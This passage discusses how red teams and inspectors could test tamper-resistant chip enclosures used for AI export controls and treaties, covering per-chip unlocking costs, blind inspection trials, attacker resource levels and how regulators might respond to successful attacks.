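A red team should keep working after it unlocks its first chip. That chip might take six months, but for export controls the important figure is the cost of unlocking the hundredth. If a smuggler's customer will pay $45,000 for a working chip, an extra $1,000 to unlock it will not discourage the sale. For enforcement, the team should find out whether each chip takes closer to 10 hours or 1,000 hours, because that difference determined the result in the earlier example of 100,000 chips.

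Tests of tamper evidence need inspectors as well as attackers. Organisers could give the inspectors a mix of altered and untouched devices without saying which were which. If the inspectors recognised all 30 altered devices in a trial, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true recognition rate was above 90%. That result would apply only to the kinds of tampering in the trial. A different method might leave no trace the inspectors knew how to find, so several teams should prepare the devices independently.

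If a red team with the resources of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale cannot defeat an enclosure, that is useful evidence that criminal groups could not either. It is much weaker evidence about an OC4 operation, which has ten times the people and budget. Test reports should state the team's budget, time, equipment and access, so that regulators do not accept a small test as evidence that the enclosure is secure in a much harder setting.

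Treaty equipment needs to be tested by the most capable attackers, many of whom work for governments. Baker and colleagues suggest using intelligence agencies, or an international competition run by the US standards agency NIST. An agency that found a flaw might keep it secret for its own use, so the rival state would have no reason to believe a report that found none. Each state would therefore have to run its own tests and approve the equipment separately. An open competition could produce evidence that both states accept, though its participants might lack the resources of a state laboratory.

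Petrie and Aarne would test enclosures under realistic conditions, including maintenance. An enclosure that survives an attack in a laboratory may fail when technicians open it every week. The final test should cover the devices, staff and procedures together.

If a later attack succeeds, the regulator should move the mechanism back to an easier setting until someone repairs the flaw and the red team has tried again. If nobody can repair the flaw, it will have to add inspections or stop approving exports that depend on the mechanism.
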